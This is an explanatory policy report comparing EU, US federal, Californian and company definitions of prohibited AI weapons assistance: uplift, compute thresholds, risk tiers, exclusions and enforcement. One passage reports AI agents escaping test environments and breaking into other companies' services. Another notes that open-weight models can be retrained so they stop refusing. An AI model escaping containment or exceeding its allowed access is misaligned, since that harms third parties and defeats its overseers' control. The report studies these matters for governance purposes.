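# How the EU, the United States and China define prohibited AI help with weapons, and whom each definition can bind

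## What a public definition of prohibited weapons assistance is

General-purpose AI models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer questions about chemistry, biology, engineering and software, and some of those answers would help a person build or use a weapon. Weapons assistance is information, advice or work by an AI model that helps someone design, make, acquire or use a weapon. Public authorities in the European Union, the United States and China have each written texts on what developers should do to prevent it. Suppose three people, in Lyon, Denver and Chengdu, each tell the same model that they have a tiny sample of a dangerous pathogen and ask how to grow enough of it to infect others. They live under different governments, and at least one government also has authority over the company that built the model. Which government's rule decides how the model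 answers each person?

The company's own definition applies first. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, includes a nearly identical request as a worked example, with a one-line refusal as the correct reply. The rule behind the example has what OpenAI calls root authority, which means that only OpenAI can write it and neither users nor businesses that build on the model can override it. National law has a limited role. Where a country's law requires the model to leave out more than OpenAI's own rules do, the model must tell the user what kind of information is missing and why.

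Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which sets the terms for using the Claude models, prohibits illegal transactions to acquire, sell or transfer weapons. It also forbids users to break the laws of their own jurisdiction. Because the policy relies on local law on this point, it may allow a question about buying a rifle from a user in Denver but prohibit the same question from a user in Chengdu.

### Uplift and dual-use knowledge

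Most texts on prohibited weapons assistance single out chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Palayer and Bruun (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, call these "prohibited weapons" and warn that some civilian AI models could give malicious actors the knowledge to develop and use them. The label fits chemical and biological weapons best, since international conventions ban both outright, and nuclear weapons less well, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five states that have them. Palayer and Bruun also cover autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack targets without human intervention. The AI in those systems is part of the weapon, whereas weapons assistance concerns a model that helps a person get or use a weapon.

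Uplift is the increase in what a person can do with a model over what they could do without it. It can be written as *U = p₁ − p₀*, where *p₁* is the chance that someone completes a task with the model and *p₀* is the chance with only the other tools at hand. Suppose a model raises a novice's chance from 1 to 6 per cent and a trained microbiologist's from 60 to 70. The microbiologist gains more percentage points, but the novice's chance grows sixfold, and there are far more novices than microbiologists. A rule against "significant" uplift has to specify which of these measures counts or leave that decision to someone else. Researchers can estimate uplift with a human uplift study, which compares the success rates of a group that attempts a task with the model and another that attempts it without. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice for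 developers under the EU's AI Act, includes such studies among its examples of suitable tests.

The term *p₀* in the formula is awkward because its value changes. OpenAI lets its models translate or summarise dangerous text that a user has pasted in, reasoning that someone who already has the text gains little from a translation, but the models may not fill gaps in the text or correct it. The EU code applies similar reasoning to theft: a developer need not meet the code's security commitment for a model that is less capable than one whose parameters anyone can already download. Each provision is sensible on its own. But if each new model is allowed as long as it adds little to the models before it, many small additions can add up to a large one without any single developer exceeding the limit.

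Much of the relevant knowledge is also dual-use, which OpenAI defines as usable for both beneficial and harmful purposes. In one of its examples, the model gives a user the formula and result for the volume of a spherical bomb with a one-metre radius, but refuses if the user adds that they want to build the bomb and buy enough explosives for it. For CBRN weapons, the company draws the line by level of detail rather than by stated intent. The model may confirm that the Ebola virus is on the US list of regulated pathogens, but it may not give steps for creating, obtaining, multiplying or deploying such a weapon, even for a historical or educational purpose.

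Prohibiting help based on how detailed it is places a heavy burden on vaccine researchers, who need details. The EU code acknowledges this problem. It calls for developers to find methods that reduce biological risk without unduly reducing useful biomedical capabilities, and concedes that such precision takes more technical effort. Anthropic bases its restrictions partly on who the user is. Life scientists can apply to a verification programme and, if the company accepts them, work with adjusted safeguards. This helps scientists with institutional backing, but probably does less for those whose credentials an American company finds hard to check.

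### Hosted and open-weight models

These refusals and exceptions depend on the developer still controlling the model. The developer keeps that control when the model is hosted, meaning that it runs on the provider's servers. Anthropic, for example, monitors use, blocks some outputs as they arise, and can warn, slow down, suspend or cut off a user whom it suspects of a breach. But anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, run it on their own machine, where the developer can't monitor its use, and retrain it so that it no longer refuses.

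Whether a model is hosted or open-weight affects what a rule can demand. Under the EU code, a developer that finds a model's risks unacceptable must, as necessary, keep the model off the market, restrict it, withdraw it or recall it. Recall works for a hosted model, but for an open-weight model it means taking down a download page while existing copies remain. The code evidently accounts for this, since its examples of safety measures include withholding the parameters at first and widening access in stages. Any definition meant to govern an open-weight model has to apply mainly before release.

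### Six parts of a definition

A public definition is a statement by a legislature, government or official body of the weapons assistance, or the weapons risk, that someone must prevent. A company's usage policy is not a public definition, even if it uses the same words. Such a definition can be analyzed with six questions: which weapons it covers, which acts of help it covers, how much harm or uplift it requires, whom it binds, whom it exempts, and what legal force it has. The same questions apply to company rules, and Anthropic's weapons clause is detailed enough to show what depends on each answer.

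The list of prohibited weapons can change between versions of a policy. Tech Edition's *Anthropic updates AI rules to address rising safety concerns* reports that an earlier version of Anthropic's policy covered weapons, explosives and other systems "designed to cause harm to or loss of human life", and that a revision named CBRN weapons and high-yield explosives. The present clause also covers improvised explosive devices, armed drones and targeting software. Lists can differ even within one document. OpenAI includes cyber, biological and nuclear weapons among its red lines, but its rule on hazardous information names the four CBRN classes and omits cyber. Whoever writes a definition has to decide whether malicious software counts as a weapon.

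A definition of prohibited help names the acts it covers. For CBRN weapons and explosive devices, Anthropic's list includes design, synthesis, acquisition, testing and planning a deployment, and a separate item covers altering an agent to make it deadlier or harder to detect. A definition limited to making weapons would not cover a model that finds a supplier for the ingredients or helps choose where to release the weapon.

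Anthropic's clause prohibits designing any weapon, however crude, and does not specify an amount of harm or uplift. Public texts tend to set a threshold, which can apply to uplift (how much the model adds) or harm (how bad the outcome would be). A model that takes a teenager from no idea to a working pipe bomb gives large uplift towards a comparatively small harm, while one that saves an expert team a week on a nerve agent gives small uplift towards a much larger harm. A definition with only one of these thresholds will allow one of these cases.

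The texts also differ in whom they bind. Anthropic's text addresses everyone who submits inputs to the company's products. The EU code addresses only the largest developers; the experts who drafted it assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would come under the obligations. The code has no rules for users, so the person in Lyon who asks about the pathogen does not breach it. If she has committed an offence, it is under ordinary criminal law.

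Exemptions matter most for governments, which are the main lawful makers of weapons. Anthropic reserves the right to adapt its restrictions by contract to the public mission of certain governmental customers, if the safeguards are adequate "in Anthropic's judgment". A legislature writing a public definition must also decide whether to exempt governments, as well as licensed laboratories, academic research and small firms.

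The legal force of these definitions ranges from advice to criminal penalties. A user who breaches a usage policy loses their account. The EU code is voluntary, though CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called its safety chapter the clearest statement to that date of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. Developers that decline to sign the code must still comply with the AI Act. The Act's rules for general-purpose models become enforceable in 2026 for new models and in 2027 for existing ones, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

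### Public texts name risks, and companies write the refusals

The main texts written for AI describe risks and leave developers to manage them, rather than listing what a model must not tell people. The EU code describes this process in the most detail. A developer that signs it must treat CBRN attacks and accidents as a risk to examine. It writes scenarios of how its model might contribute, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It also sets its own risk tiers, which it must define in terms of what the model can do, and uses them to decide, with a safety margin, whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the developer chooses countermeasures. The code gives eight examples, including training the model to refuse, cleaning the training data, filtering inputs and outputs, and restricting access to vetted users. Finally, the developer sends the EU's AI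 Office a report that includes its own list of the topics on which the model is meant to refuse.

California's SB 53 has a similar structure. Its duties depend on "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk of mass casualties or very large property damage. The AI Safety Governance Frameworks published in China in 2024 and 2025 also have a similar structure, pairing risks with measures against them.

There are good reasons to write public texts this way. A statute that listed forbidden questions would be out of date within months, and the list would show readers which questions are worth asking. OpenAI faces the same difficulty on a small scale, and has blacked out the name of the organism and the method in the public version of its pathogen example. A list also could not easily cover the sphere example, which depends on what else the user has written.

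Nobody can tell from the public text whether a given answer is allowed. Two developers could both comply with the EU code and draw the line in different places, and either could move it without a parliament's approval. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) took effect on 6 June 2024 and has already been archived. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that any employee may propose a change to the Model Spec and that staff from several departments approve the final text. It defends writing detailed rules on the ground that outsiders can criticise a published rule, whereas a bare instruction to be helpful and safe would leave the choice of what to refuse to the model. That is a fair argument for publishing the rules, but it doesn't address who should approve them. OpenAI collects public feedback and has acted on it, but feedback gives the public much less control than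 a vote would.

Companies also influence the public debate. Palayer and Bruun state that AI models could help malicious actors towards CBRN weapons, and their footnote cites the risk frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. One footnote is weak evidence, but if independent researchers take their account of the danger from the developers, officials may well be doing so too.

A written refusal rule also does not guarantee that a model will refuse. OpenAI acknowledges that its deployed models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec, partly because training can produce unintended behaviour. A government would have to test the model to find out what the person in Chengdu would receive.

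### Legal power, effective control and legitimacy

"Who decides?" can mean who has the legal power to set the rule, who can make it effective, or who has the moral right to set it, which is what legitimacy means here. Much of the argument about AI and weapons switches between these meanings.

Several states can have legal power over the same AI answer. The host state, where someone uses the model, can regulate what companies offer on its market and punish people on its territory. The home state, where the developer is based, can regulate the developer. If an American company serves a user in Lyon, the EU and the United States can both make laws that apply to the exchange, and those laws may not agree.

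The company that runs a hosted model effectively controls it, and a state shares that control only to the extent that it can pressure the company through its staff, assets or sales. The user in Chengdu may not be allowed an account, since Anthropic keeps a list of supported regions and forbids users to provide access in breach of it. Once the three users have downloaded an open-weight model, whoever runs a copy effectively controls that copy. China still has the same legal power over the user in Chengdu, but its authorities would have to find the computer running the copy.

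Neither legal authority nor the practical ability to enforce a definition settles who has the right to set it. A company in San Francisco can refuse to help a chemist in Nairobi, lawfully and with complete effect. The chemist can still ask why that company, or the American or European officials it answers to, should determine what she may learn. Kenya wrote none of the texts, and its parliament may have a much stronger claim to decide the matter but hardly any means of doing so. Companies do not gain the right to write the rules just because only they can enforce them. Nor does a legislature deal with a danger simply by passing a law against it.

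The question of who has the right to decide is not very pressing for the pathogen request, since almost any public would want the model to refuse. It is harder for the vaccine researcher's protocol, the rifle and the defence ministry's contract. Reasonable publics can want different answers in these cases, but a model with one worldwide setting can give only one.

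## How the European Union defines weapons misuse by AI

No provision of EU law explicitly requires AI developers to keep their models from helping people build weapons. Readers have to piece the EU's definition together from the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, a recital that explains it, a threshold for training computation, and an appendix to the voluntary code of practice. Only the appendix describes weapons assistance in any detail, and it is the only one of the four that no legislature voted on.

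### From systemic risk to weapons

Article 3(65) of the AI Act sets three conditions for a systemic risk. It must be specific to "high-impact capabilities". It must have a significant impact on the Union market, either through the model's reach or through foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, meaning the companies that build products on the model. The article does not mention weapons, but a model that helped terrorists grow a pathogen would threaten public health and public security.

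The first condition is the most restrictive. The definition reproduced in SpringLex's *Annex XIII* describes high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. But a capability can stop being advanced without becoming less dangerous. Suppose that only the three best models can coach a novice through growing a pathogen today, and that a hundred cheap ones can do so in three years. On one reading, the risk is then no longer specific to the frontier, and the makers of the cheap models have no duties regarding it. On another, a capability that once counted as high-impact still counts. The chairs who led the drafting of the European Commission's safety chapter prefer the narrow reading, and have asked the Commission to confirm that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier.

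Weapons first appear in recital 110. Recitals explain a regulation's purpose, and courts use them to interpret its articles, but they impose no duties. According to the European Commission's *Recital 110* page, the recital includes CBRN risks in an open list of those that "international approaches have so far identified", and gives as an example the ways a model can lower barriers to entry, including for developing weapons. It also names factors that influence the risk, such as how a developer releases the model and whether someone could remove its guardrails, both of which matter for open-weight models.

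The duties apply only to models with systemic risk, which the Act identifies by the amount of computation used to train them. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic. A common rule of thumb estimates this total as *C ≈ 6ND*, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens comes to 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens, it comes to 1.2 × 10²⁵ and crosses the threshold, regardless of the subject of the added text.

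Because computation is a crude measure, the Act allows corrections. A developer above the threshold can contest the presumption by showing from the model's capabilities that it poses no systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and under the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, it must amend the threshold when technical progress requires it. The chairs expect pressure to amend it, citing estimates that hundreds of models will exceed 10²⁵ within a few years. But the Commission can designate only general-purpose models, so a specialised model trained on viral genomes probably falls outside these rules, even though it might help an expert weapons-maker more than a chatbot would.

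### The CBRN entry in the code, clause by clause

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Appendix 1.4 of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, rather than Article 55, describes the risks. It lists four that every signatory must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

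The CBRN entry begins with risks from "enabling" CBRN "attacks or accidents". A model can enable an attack without being its main cause. The word "accidents" makes the entry wider than weapons misuse in the ordinary sense, because it also covers people who mean no harm, such as a student who follows a model's faulty protocol and lets a pathogen escape from the laboratory.

The definition gives two ways a model can create the risk. One is "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors", which covers uplift to people who could not otherwise have managed the task. The other is significantly increasing the potential impact, which covers helping a competent team make a more harmful weapon. Either is enough, because the drafters joined them with "or". A definition that covered only uplift or only harm would miss one of these cases.

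The code sets no numerical threshold for "significantly", and the entry sets no baseline for comparison. If a novice's chance of success rises from 1 to 6 per cent, a company could call the change significant because the chance is six times higher, or insignificant because 94 attempts in 100 would still fail. There is no minimum number of casualties either.

The entry lists six stages: design, development, acquisition, release, distribution and use. Recital 110 has no equivalent of release and distribution, which matter a great deal for a pathogen or a gas. The list is not exhaustive, because the code's glossary treats anything introduced by "including" that way. The entry therefore arguably covers help with hiding a stockpile, which none of the six words clearly covers, and help with "materials", such as a radioactive source not yet built into a device.

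Other weapons appear only in Appendix 1.3.1, which lists model capabilities that can be sources of systemic risk, including CBRN capabilities "and other such weapon acquisition or proliferation capabilities". Signatories must consider these capabilities when looking for further risks, but they may conclude that a given weapon poses no systemic risk. "Other such" could mean any weapon or only weapons of comparable destructiveness. The code says to resolve doubts in light of the probability and severity of harm and the Act's definition of systemic risk, which probably excludes a pipe bomb. Missiles and swarms of armed drones are harder to place. A company must define risk tiers for CBRN, but for a risk it has identified itself, it may use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable. Malicious software has its own entry in Appendix 1.4, with similar wording about barriers and impact, so nobody applying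 the code has to decide whether it is a weapon.

### What the company decides

The code requires the tiers to be measurable and to include at least one that the model has not reached. The company must also estimate when it will build a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far. But the code does not set where any tier begins, so two companies could treat the same model differently. With the model that raises a novice's chance of success from 1 to 6 per cent, a company that sets its limit at a doubling of that chance must add safeguards before release, while one that sets it at a chance above 50 per cent can release the model as it is. Both limits are measurable, and both companies can give reasons for them. The AI Office might find the second company's reasons poor, but it would have to base its case on words such as "appropriate" and "acceptable".

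The code's rules on testing are stricter. Testers must get at least as much out of the model as the relevant attackers could, and where appropriate the company must give them a version with the fewest safeguards, so that refusals do not hide an ability. Under the code, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless the company has searched early and found nobody qualified, or the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. A model already on the market when the code appeared in July 2025 can be the reference without having gone through the code's assessment, as long as the company knows it well enough and there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

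The company must send its report to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market, though it may delay the report by up to 15 business days. If the model is among the company's most capable, the company generally updates the report every six months. The report must contain at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, but the company may redact anything it must keep secret under the national security laws that bind it. For example, an American developer that had tested its model against classified nuclear information might lawfully send the AI Office a report without the nuclear findings.

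Incident reports will rarely reveal weapons assistance in time to prevent harm, because the reporting deadlines apply only after harm occurs. A company has ten days to report after it learns that its model was involved in a death, and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. If a user has obtained full instructions for a nerve agent but has not used them, neither deadline applies. The company could treat the case as a near miss, which is one of the code's grounds for revising the model report.

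### Prohibited practices, armed forces and export rules

The AI Act's list of banned practices, in Article 5, does not include help with weapons. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists manipulative techniques, social scoring, untargeted scraping of facial images and emotion recognition at work among the prohibitions. Since 2 December 2026, the article has also banned AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Breaking these bans carries a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. Inadequate safety precautions for a large model carry a fine of at most €15 million or 3 per cent, whichever is higher, as cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports.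 The maximum fine for neglecting the danger that a model could help with a biological weapon is therefore less than half the maximum for selling a social-scoring system.

One reason to treat help with weapons differently from social scoring is that a ban on every model able to explain how pathogens grow would also remove the ones that vaccine researchers use. A regulator can order a social-scoring system off the market without losing anything else. But the new ban on intimate images shows that the EU can prohibit a particular kind of output, and legislators did not add weapons when they reopened Article 5 in 2026.

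Article 2(3) of the Act excludes AI systems that anyone, including a ministry or a private contractor, markets or uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, which helps to explain the exclusion. It covers AI systems, meaning finished products, but not the general-purpose models underneath them. A company that offers one model to the public and a special version to a defence ministry would therefore still owe the systemic-risk duties for the public model. The ministry could use its own system to design munitions without coming under the Act, though other law would still apply to it, including the treaty ban on chemical weapons.

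Regulation 2021/821, which controls EU exports of dual-use goods, contains an older rule on help for weapons programmes, written with engineers and consultants in mind. Its definition of "technical assistance" covers instruction, advice, training and the passing on of working knowledge, including by electronic means. Article 8 requires a permit for assistance with listed dual-use items if the authorities have told the provider that the items are or may be intended for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, for missiles that could carry such weapons, or for certain military uses. A provider who already knows of such a purpose must notify the authorities, who then decide whether to require a permit.

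The export rule would seldom apply to a chatbot's answer, even though such an answer looks a lot like advice by electronic means. The rule covers help that goes from the EU to other countries or that EU residents give to foreigners, so an American company that answers a user in Lyon is outside it. It also depends on someone knowing about a particular weapons purpose, and a company whose software answers millions of questions usually does not know of one. It exempts information in the public domain and basic scientific research. The regulation also leaves open whether an automatic answer counts as assistance by the company. The export rule deals with a single act of help to a suspicious recipient, however little the help adds, while the AI Act deals with what a model could add across all its users and has no rule for any single answer.

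### Who drafted the code and who signed it

Thirteen independent experts developed the full code, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The safety chapter's title page names nine of them, including Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Marietje Schaake, a former Dutch member of the European Parliament. The Commission said the AI Office selected and appointed the chairs and vice-chairs. Model developers could take part in the general meetings like other participants, and the Commission also invited them to special workshops with the chairs. It promised to share the minutes with all participants. The chairs received 354 written submissions on the first draft, by the Commission's count.

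The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance with the Act. But *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, states that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. By September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page listed 21 signatories to the full code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter, which contains the weapons definition. It called other parts of the Act and the code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and singled out the copyright rules, according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

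Meta declined to sign the code of practice (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*), and the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Appendix 1.4 therefore does not commit Meta to anything. If the Commission challenged Meta's handling of CBRN risk, it would have to rely on the Act's general duties and the recital.

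### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that it can now evaluate a model, restrict access to it and fine its developer. A few days earlier, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the evaluation unit had 36 staff. The code's chairs had called for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit.

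The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August and describes safety questions about security, independent evaluation and monitoring after release. These questions went to about ten companies with the most advanced models, Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen said in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. All of them had answered by early November and the Commission was studying the replies, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*.

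On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, this time about AI agents that had escaped from test environments and broken into other companies' services. Virkkunen acknowledged that the companies had filed incident reports, but told reporters that the Commission lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Commission is even less likely to notice a dangerous answer in a private chat than a break-in, which has a victim who may complain.

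These incidents involved hacking rather than CBRN weapons. Virkkunen sees cybersecurity as the main risk now and biological weapons as a possible later one, cash.ch reports. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, quotes a Commission spokesman as saying in September that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases". Up to early December, the reported enforcement of the safety duties consisted of questions, and the Commission had published no decision on what "significantly lowering the barriers" means. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. The answer would matter for weapons too, because a developer's staff may work for months with a model whose biological abilities nobody outside has examined.

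### Mandate, expertise and the companies' own tiers

One advantage of the EU's approach is that elected politicians made the basic decision. The European Parliament adopted its position on the Act in March 2024, and the Council of member-state governments followed in May (SpringLex, 2024). They required developers to control systemic risks and named CBRN weapons in a recital. They left the details to people who know which steps in making a weapon are hard, which a parliament is badly placed to judge. The details can also change with the technology, whereas a tier written into the statute in 2024 would have been set for much weaker models than those now in use. Companies must reassess their frameworks at least once a year, and the chairs have recommended reviewing the code about every two years, with emergency updates in exceptional cases.

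Critics can reply that the politicians decided too little. The nine drafters were unelected, and no parliament debated the word "significantly". The companies had extra meetings with the drafters and then set the tiers that determine whether their own models pass or fail. Civil-society groups and researchers point out in an open letter to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and they urge the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

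The complaint about the drafters is weaker than the one about the companies' tiers, because the drafters' text is public, the Commission and the member states' representatives accepted it, and a company can decline to sign. Some developers publish their risk frameworks, but the code obliges them to publish only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. A member of parliament who would think a CBRN tier too lax may never find out where the company set it. The AI Office sees the full framework, and the Commission could test the model itself, reject the tier and publish its reasons. The Commission has had the power to do so since August 2026 but has not yet announced such a case.

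## How the United States defines weapons misuse by AI

While the EU has one statute and one code, the United States has several definitions, written by different bodies for different purposes. President Biden issued one in 2023, and President Trump revoked it in 2025. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted another, in almost identical words. A federal order of June 2026 covers AI models that are good at hacking but does not mention CBRN weapons. Much older criminal statutes, which punish people who help others make weapons, come closest to forbidding weapons assistance outright.

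### The 2023 order and its test for non-experts

Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, applied to "dual-use foundation models". These were large general-purpose models that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. The order's first example was "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to design, synthesise, acquire or use CBRN weapons. China's first framework uses very similar wording.

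This example sets a threshold for uplift but not for harm, and it counts only uplift to novices. A model that made novices much more likely to succeed in growing a pathogen might have met it. A model that helped only trained microbiologists would not have, although the government could have tried to apply the order's more general wording to it. A model also met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to stop users from exploiting the ability, which makes sense for open-weight models.

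Developers had to report to the federal government on their training runs, how they protected the parameters, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. Until the Commerce Department settled the technical conditions, the order applied this duty to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as viral genomes, the threshold was 10²³, a thousandth as much. Neither the EU's AI Act nor any of the three state laws sets a separate threshold for such models.

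The order did not forbid anyone from releasing a model, however dangerous. It lasted less than fifteen months, because Trump could revoke it without a vote in Congress and did so on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office.

### What the federal government asks for now

The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, still treats CBRN weapons and explosives as possible risks from the most powerful models. It assigns the Commerce Department to work with developers to evaluate their models for these risks. The plan is a policy document and does not bind any company.

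The main order since then is the White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), which Trump signed on 2 June. It creates a category of "covered frontier model" defined entirely by "advanced cyber capabilities". Officials develop a classified set of tests and a threshold, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models exceed it. A model that could guide a novice through growing a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the category.

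Developers can ask the government whether a model is covered. They can also give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Both steps are voluntary, and the order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise any mandatory licence or clearance. Another section tells the attorney general to prioritise prosecutions of people who use AI to break into computers. That section cites statutes on identity fraud, computer intrusion and wire fraud, but none of the weapons statutes.

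Publishing the threshold for hacking ability would show attackers which skills the government fears most. But keeping it secret means nobody outside the government and the companies can check where it is or whether officials apply it evenly. Apart from export controls, including a directive of 12 June 2026, no federal rule written for AI appears to require a private developer to find out whether its model helps with CBRN weapons, which leaves regulation of that subject largely to the states.

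### California's definition, part by part

Governor Gavin Newsom signed *California SB 53* (2025) on 29 September 2025. Its central term is "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done one of three things in that incident, and the one that concerns weapons is giving "expert-level assistance" with the "creation or release" of a CBRN weapon.

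These conditions must all hold at once. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the casualty figure and the weapons clause separately, as though either were enough, but the statute requires both. A model that gives expert-level help with a nerve agent poses no catastrophic risk in the legal sense if the worst foreseeable result is one poisoning.

California's statute does not define "expert-level assistance". The words most naturally describe the quality of the help, whereas the 2023 order described the change in what the user could do. Suppose a novice uses a model to work through textbook steps, and a trained microbiologist uses one to find out why her cultures keep dying. The novice gains far more, and the order's example was about people like him. But the microbiologist gets help that only a specialist could otherwise give, so her case fits California's wording better.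 A developer could argue either way about whether the novice received expert-level assistance.

"Creation or release" is also narrower than the EU code's six stages. Help with finding ingredients is probably part of creation, but help with buying a finished weapon is hard to fit under either word. The weapons clause omits conventional explosives, so a model that helped someone build a truck bomb like the one that killed 168 people in Oklahoma City in 1995 would not meet it.

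A different clause covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. It probably does not apply if a criminal has a model write malicious software and then directs the attack himself, even if the damage exceeds $1 billion. The federal order, by contrast, concerns a model's ability to hack, regardless of who directs the attack.

The anthrax letters of 2001 show how the harm threshold might work. They killed five people and made 17 others ill, well short of 50. By some estimates the total damage, including the cost of decontaminating buildings, exceeded $1 billion, but the sender posted the letters in two batches, which a lawyer could call two incidents. The threshold excludes less than this example suggests, because a developer has to judge what is foreseeable before anything happens, and a working weapon made from a contagious pathogen could foreseeably harm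 thousands. The figure of 50 probably matters most for chemical weapons, where similar help can lead to one death or to hundreds.

A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later training. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the same threshold in the Illinois law mirrors the one in the 2023 order. A developer that uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations for the first training run and 2 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scored attempts, reaches 1.1 × 10²⁶ and comes under the law. A model trained with only 5 × 10²⁵ operations falls under the EU's presumption of systemic risk, but its developer has no duties in California.

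### The three exclusions

California's law does not count information towards catastrophic risk if it is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model". This gives the law a baseline, which the CBRN entry in the EU code lacks. It also deals with the problem of small additions, because a developer's model is compared with sources such as libraries and websites, so the developer cannot excuse its model's answer by pointing out that a rival's model gives the same one.

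The phrase "substantially similar form" is harder to apply. Most of the facts in a weapons protocol may be public but scattered across many articles in several languages. A model that collects them, removes the mistakes and puts the steps in order produces something nobody could have looked up, so the exclusion probably would not cover it. The exclusion would cover a standard textbook account of how bacteria grow, which matters to students and to companies that do not want to treat every biology lesson as a hazard.

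The second exclusion is for lawful activity of the federal government, so a federal nuclear weapons laboratory's lawful use of a frontier model does not count toward the developer's catastrophic risk. The exclusion does not cover state governments or allies, so the British defence ministry's lawful work is not excluded. The third exclusion covers harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. It adds little, since the definition already requires a material contribution.

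### Publishing a limit and keeping to it

SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a framework that explains how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, test for them and respond. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model, and they must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The law does not forbid a developer to release a model that poses such a risk. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) calls this "a very light-touch approach" and notes that the bill sets no particular standards for what companies disclose.

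California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation, including for breaking its own framework. Strict, precise limits are easier to break than vague ones, so the law gives companies some reason to promise little. Publication gives them a reason to promise more, because customers, journalists and rivals can compare the promises. The public can read the framework itself, apart from redactions for trade secrets, security and similar reasons, whereas the EU code requires at most a published summary.

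California's duty to report incidents is weaker than the EU's. A developer has 15 days to report harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, or 24 hours if it discovers an imminent danger of death or serious injury. If a user poisons one person with a model's help, the EU code's ten-day deadline applies, but California's 15-day deadline probably doesn't unless the case also involved stolen parameters or a loss of control over the model.

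Much of this narrowness came from bargaining. In 2024 Newsom vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down completely. According to the Assembly committee, legislators then narrowed SB 53 to meet opponents' concerns. They removed its audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and added the exclusions for public information and federal activity. Anthropic supported the bill. Two industry groups opposed it, and three more, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed it unless amended.

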